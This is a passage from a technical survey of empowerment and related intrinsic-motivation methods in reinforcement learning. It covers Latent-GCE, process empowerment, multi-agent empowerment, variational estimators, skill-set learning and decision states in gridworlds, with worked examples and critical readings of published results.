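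Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, introduced Latent-GCE, which learns the matrix G from experience. Neural networks translate observations and action sequences into short lists of numbers, called latent codes. Another network predicts G from the code of the current state. Training rewards the networks for two things: recovering the original inputs from their codes, and predicting the code of the final state as G times the code of the actions. Water-filling then gives the empowerment of the state, which serves as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. (The printed capacity formula omits the square on the singular values, which the derivation requires.)

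Zhao and colleagues tested the method on several systems:

- For a ball in a box, Latent-GCE and four other methods all assigned the highest empowerment to the middle. In a separate test of control, Latent-GCE and two of these methods all learned to keep the ball there.
- On the pendulum, only Latent-GCE balanced it consistently in the same three-way comparison. It also learned to swing the pendulum up from 64 × 64-pixel images, using two consecutive frames so that the velocity was visible.
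- For a pole on a cart, it matched the final performance of agents rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright.
- A one-legged robot called Hopper stayed standing for an evaluation of 200 steps, whereas random actions made it fall. The horizon here was 64 steps.

The Latent-GCE paper checks its pendulum map against an "analytical" map computed with the same Gaussian approximation. The agreement shows that the networks learned G well, but not that the approximation is accurate. The noise applies to the latent code, so the noise level has no fixed meaning in radians or pixels. Researchers still used Latent-GCE as a baseline in 2026.

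An additional experiment in the paper tests bottlenecks in a 20 × 20 box, which a wall divides into two halves connected by two tunnels. Empowerment was low inside the tunnels, where the agent often bumps into the walls. Each tunnel is 10 units long, and the agent can move at most 2.5 units along it within its five-step horizon, so it can't get out from the middle in that time. As with doorways in thick walls, a short horizon results in low empowerment in a passage the agent needs to use.

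### Reacting while looking ahead

All the estimates so far use action sequences fixed in advance. This is a questionable way to evaluate an unstable position, where an agent normally keeps correcting small errors. The acrobot's balancing action was a partial exception because it put a feedback controller inside an otherwise fixed sequence.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, let every action in the look-ahead depend on what the agent has observed up to that point. Process empowerment is the highest mutual information between the final state and the whole preceding history of actions and observations:

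E(s₀) = max I(S_T+1; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T | s₀),

where the maximum is over all policies that react to that history. The authors compute it with an extended version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that updates the policy for each time step in turn. Without noise, it equals ordinary empowerment.

The main example is a gridworld with a narrow bridge, three steps long, between water on both sides. A large open area lies on the far side. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water ends all control. Ordinary empowerment dips on the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that follows its slope stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so its slope leads the agent over, although the bridge itself is still not a peak.

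In another test, a simple controller pushed the agent along a corridor towards a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, but some of the agent's moves followed empowerment instead. Both kinds of empowerment guided it around the obstacle when there was no noise, but only process empowerment did when a fifth of its moves were random.

Process empowerment can be positive even when the agent has no control, which is a drawback for finding salient states. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to the left or right room on the first step, and it stays there whatever it does. The observation after the first step then reveals the final state, so process empowerment is one bit even though the agent controls nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes such effects of noise, and they describe a purer version that would leave out the intermediate observations, but they have no comparable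 algorithm for it. Part of the gap between the two kinds of empowerment in noisy worlds may therefore reflect predictability instead of control. Their experiments cover only discrete worlds, and nobody has yet used process empowerment to re-examine the pendulum.

### Pendulums that pull on each other

The upright position may also lose its advantage when other agents are involved. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian formula to several agents by treating the other agents' actions as additional noise for each agent. Each agent allocates its power by water-filling, which changes the noise for the others, and the calculation repeats until no agent can gain by changing its allocation.

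An elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums, and each agent controlled a motor at its own pendulum's hinge. When one motor was much stronger, that agent tended to hold its pendulum upright and prevent the other from rising. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had. If one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other could reach the upright position even with a motor too weak to do so alone. A pendulum counted as upright if it was within one radian (57°) of the vertical, which is a generous criterion.

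In a simulated flock of 125 agents, each agent observed only its own heading. When the agents maximised empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Otherwise, they aligned with their neighbours and lost most of their control over their own headings. The states with high empowerment are arrangements of the whole group, so an agent could not find them by evaluating its own position and heading alone.

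## Gridworlds seen as images: estimating empowerment with neural networks

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to enumerate every possible outcome, which is infeasible when the observation is an image. Even a 20 × 20 image of black and white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, about 10¹²⁰. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this enumeration by training neural networks on an agent's own experience. The agent saw its gridworld only as pixels and had no model of the dynamics. Its estimates of empowerment were highest at places such as the middle of a room, a key and a pushable box.

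### Guessing the actions from their result

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can ask how much the final state reveals about the actions instead of the reverse:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

The first term is easy to calculate because the agent knows how it chooses its actions. The second depends on p(a | s, s′), the probability that the agent took sequence a, given that it started in s and ended in s′. Calculating this probability requires the dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with q(a | s, s′), the guess of a neural network that sees only the start and end states. The mutual information then splits into three parts:

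I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s, s′) + average of log [p(a | s, s′) / q(a | s, s′)].

The last part is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the guesses, which is never negative. Dropping it leaves the variational lower bound, which Mohamed and Rezende took from earlier work by Barber and Agakov:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s, s′).

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same derivation line by line. The bound is exact if the network's probabilities are correct, even when they leave some uncertainty. If two equally likely sequences lead to the same cell, the correct probability is 50% for each, and this uncertainty rightly lowers the result.

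Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among four sequences that each lead to a different room. Its choice has an entropy of 2 bits, which is also the mutual information. If the network always gives the correct sequence a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.9 = 1.85 bits.

The agent can estimate the bound by averaging over outcomes it has experienced, without knowing how probable each outcome was. Jung and colleagues' sampling method needed those probabilities for every action sequence. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) applies the same bound when a model of the dynamics is available, and improves the guesses and the choice of actions by following gradients through the model.

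### Training the networks in turn

Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so the agent has to improve its action distribution ω(a | s) as well as the guesses. The two take turns:

1. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, condenses the current image into a short vector s. The agent draws a sequence a from ω(a | s) and carries it out, and the network condenses the final image into s′.
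2. The guessing network adjusts its weights to raise log q(a | s, s′) for the sequence the agent really took. It guesses one action at a time, taking the previous action into account.
3. For fixed guesses, the best action distribution is ω(a | s) = exp(u(s, a)) / Z(s). Here u(s, a) is the average of ln q(a | s, s′) over the outcomes of a, and Z(s) is the sum of exp(u(s, a)) over all sequences.
4. With this distribution, the bound equals ln Z(s), which is the new estimate of empowerment.

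Suppose two sequences lead to cell X and a third leads to cell Y. If the agent initially chooses among the three with equal probability, a good network learns to assign probability ½ to each of the first two and 1 to the third. The sum Z is then ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, so the estimate is ln 2, or one bit, the correct value for two reachable cells. Under the new action distribution, the agent reaches each cell half the time. Mohamed and Rezende show that one such update is always enough if the world is deterministic and the network's probabilities are exact.

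With perfect guesses, step 3 is the same as the Blahut–Arimoto update. The correct guess is q(a | s, s′) = ω(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s), so exp(u(s, a)) equals the old probability of a multiplied by the exponential of its distinctiveness. The neural version therefore replaces an exact calculation with a learned one, without changing its target. (The paper also includes a factor β, which limits how widely the action distribution can spread. The formulas here are for β = 1.)

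Computing Z(s) directly would again require enumerating all action sequences. To avoid this, further networks learn a normalised action distribution h(a | s) and a scalar ψ(s) that bring ln h(a | s) + ψ(s) as close as possible to ln q(a | s, s′). After training, ψ(s) approximates ln Z(s), so the agent can estimate a state's empowerment without trying any actions. But ψ(s) is a fitted value, so unlike the bound itself, it can be too high as well as too low.

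### What the maps showed

All the experiments used a horizon of five steps. In most of them the agent could move in four directions or do nothing.

| Environment | What stood out | Comparison with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Large room | The centre | Similar map |
| Cross-shaped room | The centre of the cross | Similar map |
| Two rooms | Cells near both doors | R² = 0.90 |
| Room with a fixed box | Low values around the box | None |
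| Room with one pushable box, or four in a row | Cells near the boxes | None |
| Two rooms with a locked door | The area around the key, then the area near the door | None |
| Corridor and maze with flowing lava | States in which a wall held back the lava | None |
| Open surface with a predator | Places away from the predator | None |

The first three environments had at most 400 states, few enough for Mohamed and Rezende to run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as a check. For the two rooms, they report a correlation coefficient of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90, the share of the variation that a fitted line explains. These figures are inconsistent because an R² of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. In the conference version, they print the fitted line, which has a slope of 1 and lies 0.083 nats too low, so the 1.00 is probably the slope.

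A constant error of 0.083 nats would not move any peaks, but the scatter around the line could. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, which is plausible for a plot with axes marked from 1.5 to 3 nats, the typical error would be about 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits. Errors of this size could shift the peak away from a doorway like the one between the 5 × 5 rooms.

The paper argues that the location of the maximum is what matters for choosing actions, and that the neural estimate therefore leads to the same behaviour as the exact one. But the agent in these experiments chose greedily, so a small error in ranking neighbouring states could make it stop early or turn the wrong way even if the estimated maximum were in the right place.

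The boxes gave the same pattern as in the 2005 experiment. Mohamed and Rezende point out that nobody had to decide whether to include the box's position in the state, because the agent could see the box. This removes one choice that shaped the earlier maps, at least for anything visible in the image.

The locked door is the closest of these cases to a task with subgoals. Empowerment was highest around the key before the agent had it, and close to the door afterward. As in the taxi grid, the two places stood out in the order an agent would need them for a task. The five-step horizon probably helped, since the agent must be near the key to pick it up and use it in that time.

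In the lava maze, the agent had nine actions, including four that each placed a block in one direction. Lava spread from a source at the bottom and would eventually have filled the maze. The agent blocked the entrance to a corridor and stayed safe behind the wall. The useful place was again a bottleneck, but the agent went there because it could block the lava, so a map of positions alone would not have explained its choice.

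In the predator experiment, the agent and the predator were balls rolling on a surface in a physics simulation, and the agent controlled a continuous force. If the predator caught the agent, the simulation moved the agent to a random place. The agent's earlier actions then did not affect where it ended up, which explains why empowerment was higher away from the predator.

None of these later environments had exact values to compare the estimates with, so the method's accuracy is known only for small, static rooms. But the most interesting salient states come from environments where objects move.

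### How a poor guess changes the map

The derivation drops an average KL divergence that varies from state to state, so a low estimate can result from bad guesses rather than from the agent having little control. The next table shows the effect for an agent that chooses evenly among actions with distinct outcomes.

| State | True empowerment | Probability given to the correct action | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
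| Three outcomes, familiar | 1.58 bits | 0.9 | 1.43 bits |
| Four outcomes, familiar | 2.00 bits | 0.9 | 1.85 bits |
| Four outcomes, less familiar | 2.00 bits | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| Four outcomes, unfamiliar | 2.00 bits | 0.1 | −1.32 bits |

The familiar state with three outcomes scores higher than two states that offer more control. Anyone who used this map to choose subgoals would pick the wrong state. In the last row the bound is negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

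Errors like these probably vary from state to state. The network learns from the agent's recent experience, so it should predict best in places the agent visits often. The action distribution also gives little weight to sequences that the network predicts badly, so the agent tries them less and collects fewer examples. For both reasons, the method may underestimate empowerment in a state that gives the agent a new ability, such as when it first holds a key.

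Using the estimate as a reward adds another distribution to learn. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent that stabilises a system this way has to learn three: the guesses, the action distribution used to measure empowerment, and the policy it follows.

### A new guesser for each candidate skill set

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment*, argue that most methods of this kind, including the 2015 method, use a loose bound, which can be far below the true value. They mainly criticize later work that applies the same bound to skills, such as variational intrinsic control, which the next section describes. In these methods, a network learns to guess which of the agent's current skills led to a state. The agent then uses the same network to judge a changed set of skills, for which the guesses may be wrong.

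Suppose an agent has four skills and can reach four rooms. Skills 1 and 2 both lead to the north room, and skills 3 and 4 both lead to the east room. The mutual information is 1 bit, and a well-trained network gives the right skill a probability of ½. Now suppose skill 2 changes to lead to the west room and skill 4 to the south room. Each skill then has its own room, and the mutual information rises to 2 bits. But the network has no examples from the west and south rooms, so suppose it assigns each skill a probability of ¼ there. The bound for the new set is 2 − (1 + 2 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.5 bits, which is lower than the old set's 1 bit, so the agent would reject the improvement.

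Levy and colleagues' remedy, Skillset Empowerment, trains the guesser afresh for each candidate set of skills before scoring it. In the example, the new set would then receive its full 2 bits. The algorithm represents a skill set as the weights of a neural network and treats the whole set as one choice with one score. It cannot try every combination of weights, so it varies one weight at a time and trains a separate guesser and score predictor for each weight. Even a small network can need thousands of these models. The agent also needs a simulator to try out so many candidates.

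Skillset Empowerment was tested in worlds with a lot of randomness. In one, after every action, the agent jumped to the corresponding position in one of four rooms, chosen at random. In another, the agent moved across a coloured QR code that changed completely after each action. The agent couldn't control which room it landed in or what the QR code looked like, but it could control its position within the room or image. Skillset Empowerment learned skill sets of 3.5 to 8.7 nats, while variational intrinsic control stayed between −0.6 and 0.2 nats.

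The algorithms in these comparisons differ in several ways. *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) includes a cleaner test, in which one version of the new algorithm differs only in its guesser, which doesn't take the candidate skills into account.

| Environment | Guesser for each candidate | Guesser for current skills only |
|---|---|---|
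| Room, agent observes its coordinates | 8.0 nats | 4.1 nats |
| Same room with two random extra numbers | 7.6 nats | 3.6 nats |
| Room seen as a 32 × 32 image | 5.7 nats | 2.1 nats |
| Same image with a random background | 4.7 nats | 2.1 nats |
| Two crossing hallways, as an image | 4.5 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Room with a movable object, as an image | 6.4 nats | 2.8 nats |

The gap in the first room, about 3,000 distinguishable skills versus 60, is good evidence that a loose bound can prevent an agent from learning large skill sets. However, part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the scores are lower bounds and a weaker guesser can also make good skills look worse.

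*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) removed the need for a full simulator. The agent predicts a short code for the final state from its actions, instead of the whole image. The score is higher if the codes make it easy to tell the skills apart, and lower if the code predicted from the actions disagrees with the code computed from the state the agent reached. This penalty prevents two routes to the same place from counting as two skills. In five environments, the learned skill sets were about as large as those of Skillset Empowerment, or larger. The method uses fixed action sequences, so it is limited to short horizons, especially when there is much randomness.

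These papers don't show how well their estimates identify salient states. They report the size of a skill set from one starting state or as an average over many, and none compares an empowerment map with exact values. Even a tight bound doesn't guarantee that the search has found the best skills. A loose bound can still give a fairly accurate map, as the 2015 method did in small static rooms, but nobody has measured how far a loose bound moves the map's peaks in the harder environments. Researchers still used the 2015 method as a baseline in 2026.

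### Empowerment as a bonus in tasks with reward

Two studies added empowerment to an ordinary reward and tested whether this helped the agent learn faster. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019), Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya rewarded the agent with a weighted sum of the task's reward and the term log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)], where π is the agent's policy. The average of this term is the mutual information between the next action and the next state.

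One of their gridworlds has an upper and a lower room connected by a door, and a move ends in the intended cell only 20% of the time. With no weight on the reward, the values were high in the middle of each room and at the door. They were low at the goal because the episode ended there and the agent lost all control. As weight shifted from empowerment to the reward, the high values moved to the goal. The empowerment bonus therefore favored a doorway on the way to the goal, but when used alone it also discouraged the agent from finishing the task.

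Leibfried and colleagues then tested two versions of the idea on simulated robots, with ten runs per method. In one, a single agent pursued both reward and empowerment. In the other, empowerment was learned separately and added as a bonus to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. Both versions learned faster at first in three pendulum tasks. The combined agent also started better with a four-legged robot called Ant, and the bonus helped with the one-legged Hopper and a humanoid. Neither version was consistently better than soft actor-critic alone. The researchers explain that a task can reward states with low empowerment, so that the two signals conflict. But for the robots they report only the reward earned, not whether the robots spent more time in empowered states or whether the signals conflicted in the tasks where the bonus failed.

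*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) used gridworlds where the only reward comes at the end. The agent trained two networks to predict its next view, one of which was also given the action. The bonus was the difference between their errors. It is large where knowing the action helps predict the next view, which happens when the agent has control. The bonus relates to empowerment only under three simplifying assumptions listed in the paper, and it covers a single step. It also depends on the actions the agent actually takes, so it is closer to effective than to potential empowerment.

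They compared this agent with one that received no bonus and with a "curious" one that received a bonus for unfamiliar views. The table gives the average number of time steps, over ten runs, before each agent solved the task reliably. A run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

| Task | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
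| Find a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Fetch a key from one room to open another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

With closed but unlocked doors, the empowerment bonus made learning ten times faster, though learning with curiosity was faster still. In the second task, the empowerment bonus made no clear difference. In the third, the empowerment agent learned fastest, but its lead over the agent without a bonus is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.041 comes from a one-sided test whose direction Massari and colleagues chose after looking at the learning curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

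The study measured learning speed but not where the agents earned their bonus. The empowerment agent may have learned faster because it detected doors and keys, or because any extra reward for changing its view kept it moving. The second task suggests that looking only one step ahead may be a limitation, since the main benefit of a key comes several steps after the agent picks it up.

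## Decision states in room mazes: finding subgoals by limiting what a skill may tell the agent

Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *IR-VIC*, looked for subgoals in the agent's own skills rather than in an empowerment map. Their agent learns a set of skills without reward, but is penalized whenever the choice of skill influences its actions. It can avoid the penalty in a corridor by walking straight ahead whichever skill it is following, but not at a junction, where the skills have to go different ways. The subgoals are the states where the influence stays high despite the penalty. Related papers call them decision states.

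### Learning skills from where they end

The skills come from variational intrinsic control (VIC), which Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) introduced in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. From a starting state s₀, the agent draws a skill Z, follows it until it ends, and arrives in a final state S_f. A neural network then guesses the skill from the starting and final states. The agent's reward is

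r = log q(Z | s₀, S_f) − log p(Z | s₀),

where q is the probability that the network gave to the right skill and p is the probability with which the agent drew it. The average reward is a variational lower bound on I(Z; S_f | s₀), so the agent learns skills that lead reliably to different places.

In one of Gregor and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent had 30 equally likely skills and a 20% chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. The reward for a skill was log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, if the network was certain of it, and zero if the network could only guess at random. The agent learned to use different skills to reach different small areas.

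Another gridworld shows why skills need to react to the state. A narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner, where it stays trapped for a long time. Moves also fail at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. For fixed sequences of one to six actions, empowerment was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent seeking empowerment would stay in the corridor. With reactive skills, the agent learned to reach different parts of the square.

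Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) discuss a weakness of this reward in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*. When the agent first enters a state, the network can't yet link it to any skill. With 30 equally likely skills, the reward there is about log₂ 30 − log₂ 30 = 0, compared with up to 4.91 bits in a familiar state. The agent therefore has little reason to leave the area it knows, and it can't identify a junction it never visits. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) reports that a variant of VIC that treats the agent's whole path as the skill has a biased reward when the environment is random. IR-VIC uses the version with an explicit skill index.

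### The penalty and a T-junction

IR-VIC adds a penalty to VIC and maximises

J = I(Z; S_f | s₀) − β Σ I(Z; A_t | S_t, s₀),

where the sum runs over all steps t and β sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is the effective empowerment of the skill set, which the agent estimates with VIC's lower bound. Each term of the sum measures how much the skill reveals about the next action to someone who already knows the state.

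Suppose a corridor leads to a T-junction, and the agent has two equally likely skills, one for each end of the crossbar.

| Place | Action under the "left" skill | Action under the "right" skill | Information from skill to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Ahead | Ahead | 0 bits |
| Junction | Left | Right | 1 bit |
| Left arm | Left | Never there | 0 bits |
| Right arm | Never there | Right | 0 bits |

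In the arms, the agent's position already identifies the skill, so the skill adds no information. The final state also identifies the skill, which adds 1 bit to the objective. At the junction, the agent uses 1 bit of information about the skill, which subtracts β bits. The objective is therefore J = 1 − β, or 0.99 bits for β = 0.01.

Now suppose the corridor is two cells wide and narrows to one cell at the junction, so the agent could walk in the left lane under one skill and the right lane under the other. Choosing the lane then uses 1 bit of information about the skill at the entrance. At the junction the lanes merge, so the agent's position no longer reveals the skill and the turn uses another bit. The agent has the same control over where it ends up, but J falls to 1 − 2β, or 0.98 bits. With β = 0, both ways of walking would score 1 bit, and the entrance could look just as important as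 the junction. The penalty removes differences between skills that have no effect on the outcome.

It can't remove all of them, because Modhe and colleagues prove that

I(Z; S_f | s₀) ≤ Σ I(Z; A_t | S_t, s₀).

The proof works backwards from the final state:

1. The skill can affect the final state only through the last state and the last action, so the final state contains no more information about the skill than this pair does.
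2. The information in the pair is the information in the last state plus whatever the last action adds to it.
3. The same argument applies to that last state, and so on back to the start.
4. The starting state contains no information about the skill, because the agent draws the skill independently of it. Only the contributions of the actions remain.

Each bit of control over the final state therefore incurs a penalty of at least β bits, so J ≤ (1 − β) I(Z; S_f | s₀). If β is 1 or more, the agent can do no better than ignore its skills. Modhe and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality by itself doesn't imply that the method finds useful subgoals. Whether it does depends on how the total penalty is divided among the states along the way.

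The information between skill and action is hard to compute, so IR-VIC restricts how the skill can influence the action. An encoder network takes the skill and the agent's observations as input and passes a random code M to the policy, whose only other input is the current observation. The penalty is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over M and a standard normal distribution. On average, it is at least as large as the information the code carries about the skill, and often larger. For example, suppose the two skills at the T-junction use codes of equal spread on either side of zero, and the agent turns the correct way 99% of the time. The turn then carries 0.92 bits of information about the skill, but the smallest possible penalty for such a code is 1.34 bits.

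### From supplied goals to the agent's own skills

The idea of locating subgoals by how much information the agent needs there is older than IR-VIC. *What do You Want to do Today?* (Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) introduced "relevant goal information", the amount of information an agent must keep about its goal. Van Dijk and Polani applied it to subgoals in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011). They considered a family of tasks with the same dynamics but different goals, and asked how much the agent must know about the current goal to choose the right action in each state. They treated the states where the agent had to take new goal information into account as subgoals, and automatically built a set of skills from them.

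Their motive was partly biological. Van Dijk notes in his thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), that a resting fly's eyes use 10% of its energy, and he argues that evolution favours organisms that do without unimportant information. He found that an agent that minimises goal information develops rituals, following the same routine for many goals.

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) brought this approach to neural networks. Its agent maximises the expected reward minus β I(A; G | S), where G is the goal it receives at the start of each episode. The penalty equals β times the average KL divergence between the agent's policy for the current goal and a default policy, which is the average of its policies over all goals. At the T-junction, the default policy turns left half the time. An agent that knows its goal turns the correct way every time, so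 the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the corridor, the two policies are the same, so the divergence is zero.

The penalty also made the agent's behaviour easier to transfer. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to find an object in a maze of nine connected rooms, then tested them in larger versions of the maze.

| Agent | Somewhat larger rooms | Much larger rooms |
|---|---|---|
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |
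| Same network without the penalty | 44% | 24% |
| Standard agent | 56% | 36% |

The agent with the penalty stayed near the middle of the rooms and walked straight from doorway to doorway, which works for any goal. The same network did worse without the penalty, so the network's design can't explain the improvement.

InfoBot needs a supplied goal and a reward to learn its decision states. IR-VIC replaces the goal G with the skill Z, which the agent samples itself, and replaces the reward with VIC's reward.

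### Which states stood out

An earlier workshop paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Decision States through Intrinsic Control* by Modhe, Sharma and colleagues (2019), tested the method in two small gridworlds. In the first, an empty 5 × 5 grid, the agent started in the centre and had two eight-step skills. The skills ended in opposite halves of the grid, and the decision states lay along the vertical line between the halves. In the second, a one-cell corridor led into an empty room, and the agent started at the room's entrance with 32 skills. The decision states were near the mouth of the corridor and along a horizontal line across the middle of the room.

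Unlike the entrance, the lines do not correspond to any feature of the building. Nothing in an empty square favors the vertical midline over the horizontal one, and the agent would presumably have marked the horizontal line if its two skills had divided the grid into top and bottom. In open spaces, decision states can therefore reflect an arbitrary division between skills.

The result also depended on where the agent started. When each episode began in a random cell, the map became fairly smooth and the decision states were hard to interpret, so the researchers kept the starting cell fixed. This makes sense in an open room, where the skills can diverge as soon as the agent moves, wherever it starts.

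The full paper started the agent in random cells of a four-room building and a maze. With β = 0.001, some states stood out clearly. With β = 1, the agent had less control over where it ended up and sometimes learned no skills, as expected from the inequality above. Modhe and colleagues judged that the decision states matched regularities in the environment's structure, but they did not count how many were doorways or junctions.

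The comparison method was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which rewards the agent when every state along the way, not just the last one, reveals the skill. In the maze, IR-VIC concentrated the information in fewer states than DIAYN did at a similar level of empowerment, probably because DIAYN encourages skills to differ early, whereas IR-VIC encourages them to behave alike until they have to diverge.

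### A bonus for exploring new mazes

Modhe and colleagues then tested whether decision states from one building help an agent explore another. They trained IR-VIC on a single layout of two rooms, froze the encoder, and trained a new agent in larger mazes with the reward

R_t = (task reward) + κ / √c(S_t) × I(Z; M | S_t),

where c(S_t) is the number of visits to the state and κ is a constant. On the hundredth visit, the bonus is a tenth of its original size. The encoder sees only the agent's surroundings, so it can respond to a familiar kind of place in a building it has never seen.

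The new agent started in the first room, knew the direction of the goal, and received the task reward only when it reached the goal in the last room. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

| Exploration bonus | 3 small rooms | 5 small rooms | 6 rooms, some much larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-VIC, β = 0.01 | 99.3 ± 0.3% | 99.4 ± 0.2% | 92.9 ± 1.2% |
| InfoBot, reimplemented | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 79.1 ± 11.6% | 90.9 ± 1.2% |
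| Visit counts only | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 86.8 ± 2.2% |
| Visit counts, with extra for corners and doorways | Not tested | Not tested | 85.9 ± 3.0% |
| Untrained encoder | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 98.8 ± 0.7% | 79.5 ± 5.2% |
| DIAYN | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 95.4 ± 4.1% | 0.1 ± 0.1% |

The small mazes are too easy to distinguish the methods well, because an agent that only counted its visits almost always succeeded. In the large maze, IR-VIC did about as well as InfoBot, which had received goals and rewards during its earlier training. IR-VIC's 2-point lead is within the margin of error. Its 6-point lead over the visit-counting agent is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the decision states helped.

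Goyal and colleagues had found that InfoBot had a much larger advantage over visit counts. In their experiments with five small rooms, InfoBot succeeded 85% of the time and an agent with a count-based bonus never did. Modhe and colleagues trained all their agents for about ten times as many steps, and their count-based agent succeeded 99.7% of the time. Most of the original gap was probably due to shorter training.

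Modhe and colleagues conclude from the comparison with corners and doorways that useful subgoals are hard to specify by hand. The comparison is only weak evidence against doorways as subgoals, because the agent's bonus rewarded corners as much as doorways, and they did not test a bonus for doorways alone. The bonus for these places was also only 5% larger than elsewhere, a value they chose because it worked best. None of their agents used the decision states as destinations for skills, as van Dijk and Polani's had.

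### Dependence on the penalty weight

The results depended heavily on the penalty weight, β. Modhe and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.000001, as well as zero, on a separate set of mazes. With 0.1, the estimated empowerment never rose above zero. The best value was 0.01, and performance declined with smaller values, which let the agent use more information about the skill than it needed. In theory, skills remain worthwhile for any β below 1, so the failure at 0.1 was probably due to difficulties in training or the inflated penalty on the code. The comparison used only three random seeds for each value.

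Choosing β this way requires rewards from the validation mazes. Discovering subgoals is reward-free for a given β, but the designer cannot determine from the first building which β to use. The network that guesses the skill also received the agent's exact coordinates during the earlier training, although the encoder did not.

Without a bonus for varied actions, the policy became deterministic and the agent learned no skills. The agent also had to learn some skills before the penalty was applied, so Modhe and colleagues left the penalty out for about 8,000 episodes and raised it gradually over another 8,000. They started with two skills and added more, up to 32, whenever the network could identify the current ones with more than 75% confidence. Even so, the agent learned to distinguish only a few skills, and the rest ended in the same places. Across the maps in the published version, including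 those for DIAYN, empowerment ranged from 0.51 to 2.61 nats, or about 2 to 14 distinguishable skills.

To calculate the exploration bonus in a new maze, the agent assumes that every skill is equally likely to pass through every state. In the left arm of the T-junction, the correct bonus is zero because only the "left" skill ever goes there. But the approximation also includes the encoder's response to the "right" skill, which the encoder has never had to produce there, so the bonus may be high beyond the junction. Modhe and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false in general, but report that it worked well in practice.

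### Decision states, bottleneck states and empowerment peaks

This work uses "bottleneck" in two senses. An information bottleneck limits how much information one variable can carry about another, such as how much the code M can carry about the skill. A bottleneck state is a place the agent must pass through to get from one part of the maze to another. Every inner cell of a long corridor is a bottleneck state, but the agent needs no information about its skill there. The empty 5 × 5 grid has no bottleneck states, yet the agent still has to consult its skill somewhere.

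Goyal and colleagues use a T-shaped maze to argue that decision states make better subgoals than bottleneck states. Under a loose definition of bottleneck states, every cell on the way to a goal is one, whereas only the junction is a decision state. The argument does not apply to Şimşek and Barto's stricter rule, which selects local peaks of betweenness. If each of the three branches has four cells, the junction lies between 48 pairs of other cells and each cell next to it lies between 27, so their rule also selects only the junction.

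The two ideas differ on places that every skill has to use. Suppose all of an agent's skills begin by fetching a key and walking through a door. Fetching the key is then the default behaviour, so the agent needs no information about the skill at the key's square. The square is therefore not a decision state, even though the agent can't get anywhere without the key. A planner may not need a subgoal there, because it has nothing to decide, but a subgoal could greatly help an agent that has not yet found the key.

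Decision states also differ from peaks of empowerment. Suppose a corridor has three successive forks, each with two exits, and doors lock behind the agent. The agent can end up in any of eight rooms and has one skill for each. The table gives empowerment over the final room for a horizon long enough to reach it.

| Place | Empowerment | Information from skill to action |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance corridor | 3 bits | 0 bits |
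| First fork | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Second fork | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Third fork | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Final room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment measures all the choices still ahead of the agent, so it falls along the route and has no peak at the second or third fork. The information from skill to action measures only the choice the agent makes at its current position, so it is equally high at all three forks. It adds up to 3 bits along the route, the same as the empowerment at the entrance.

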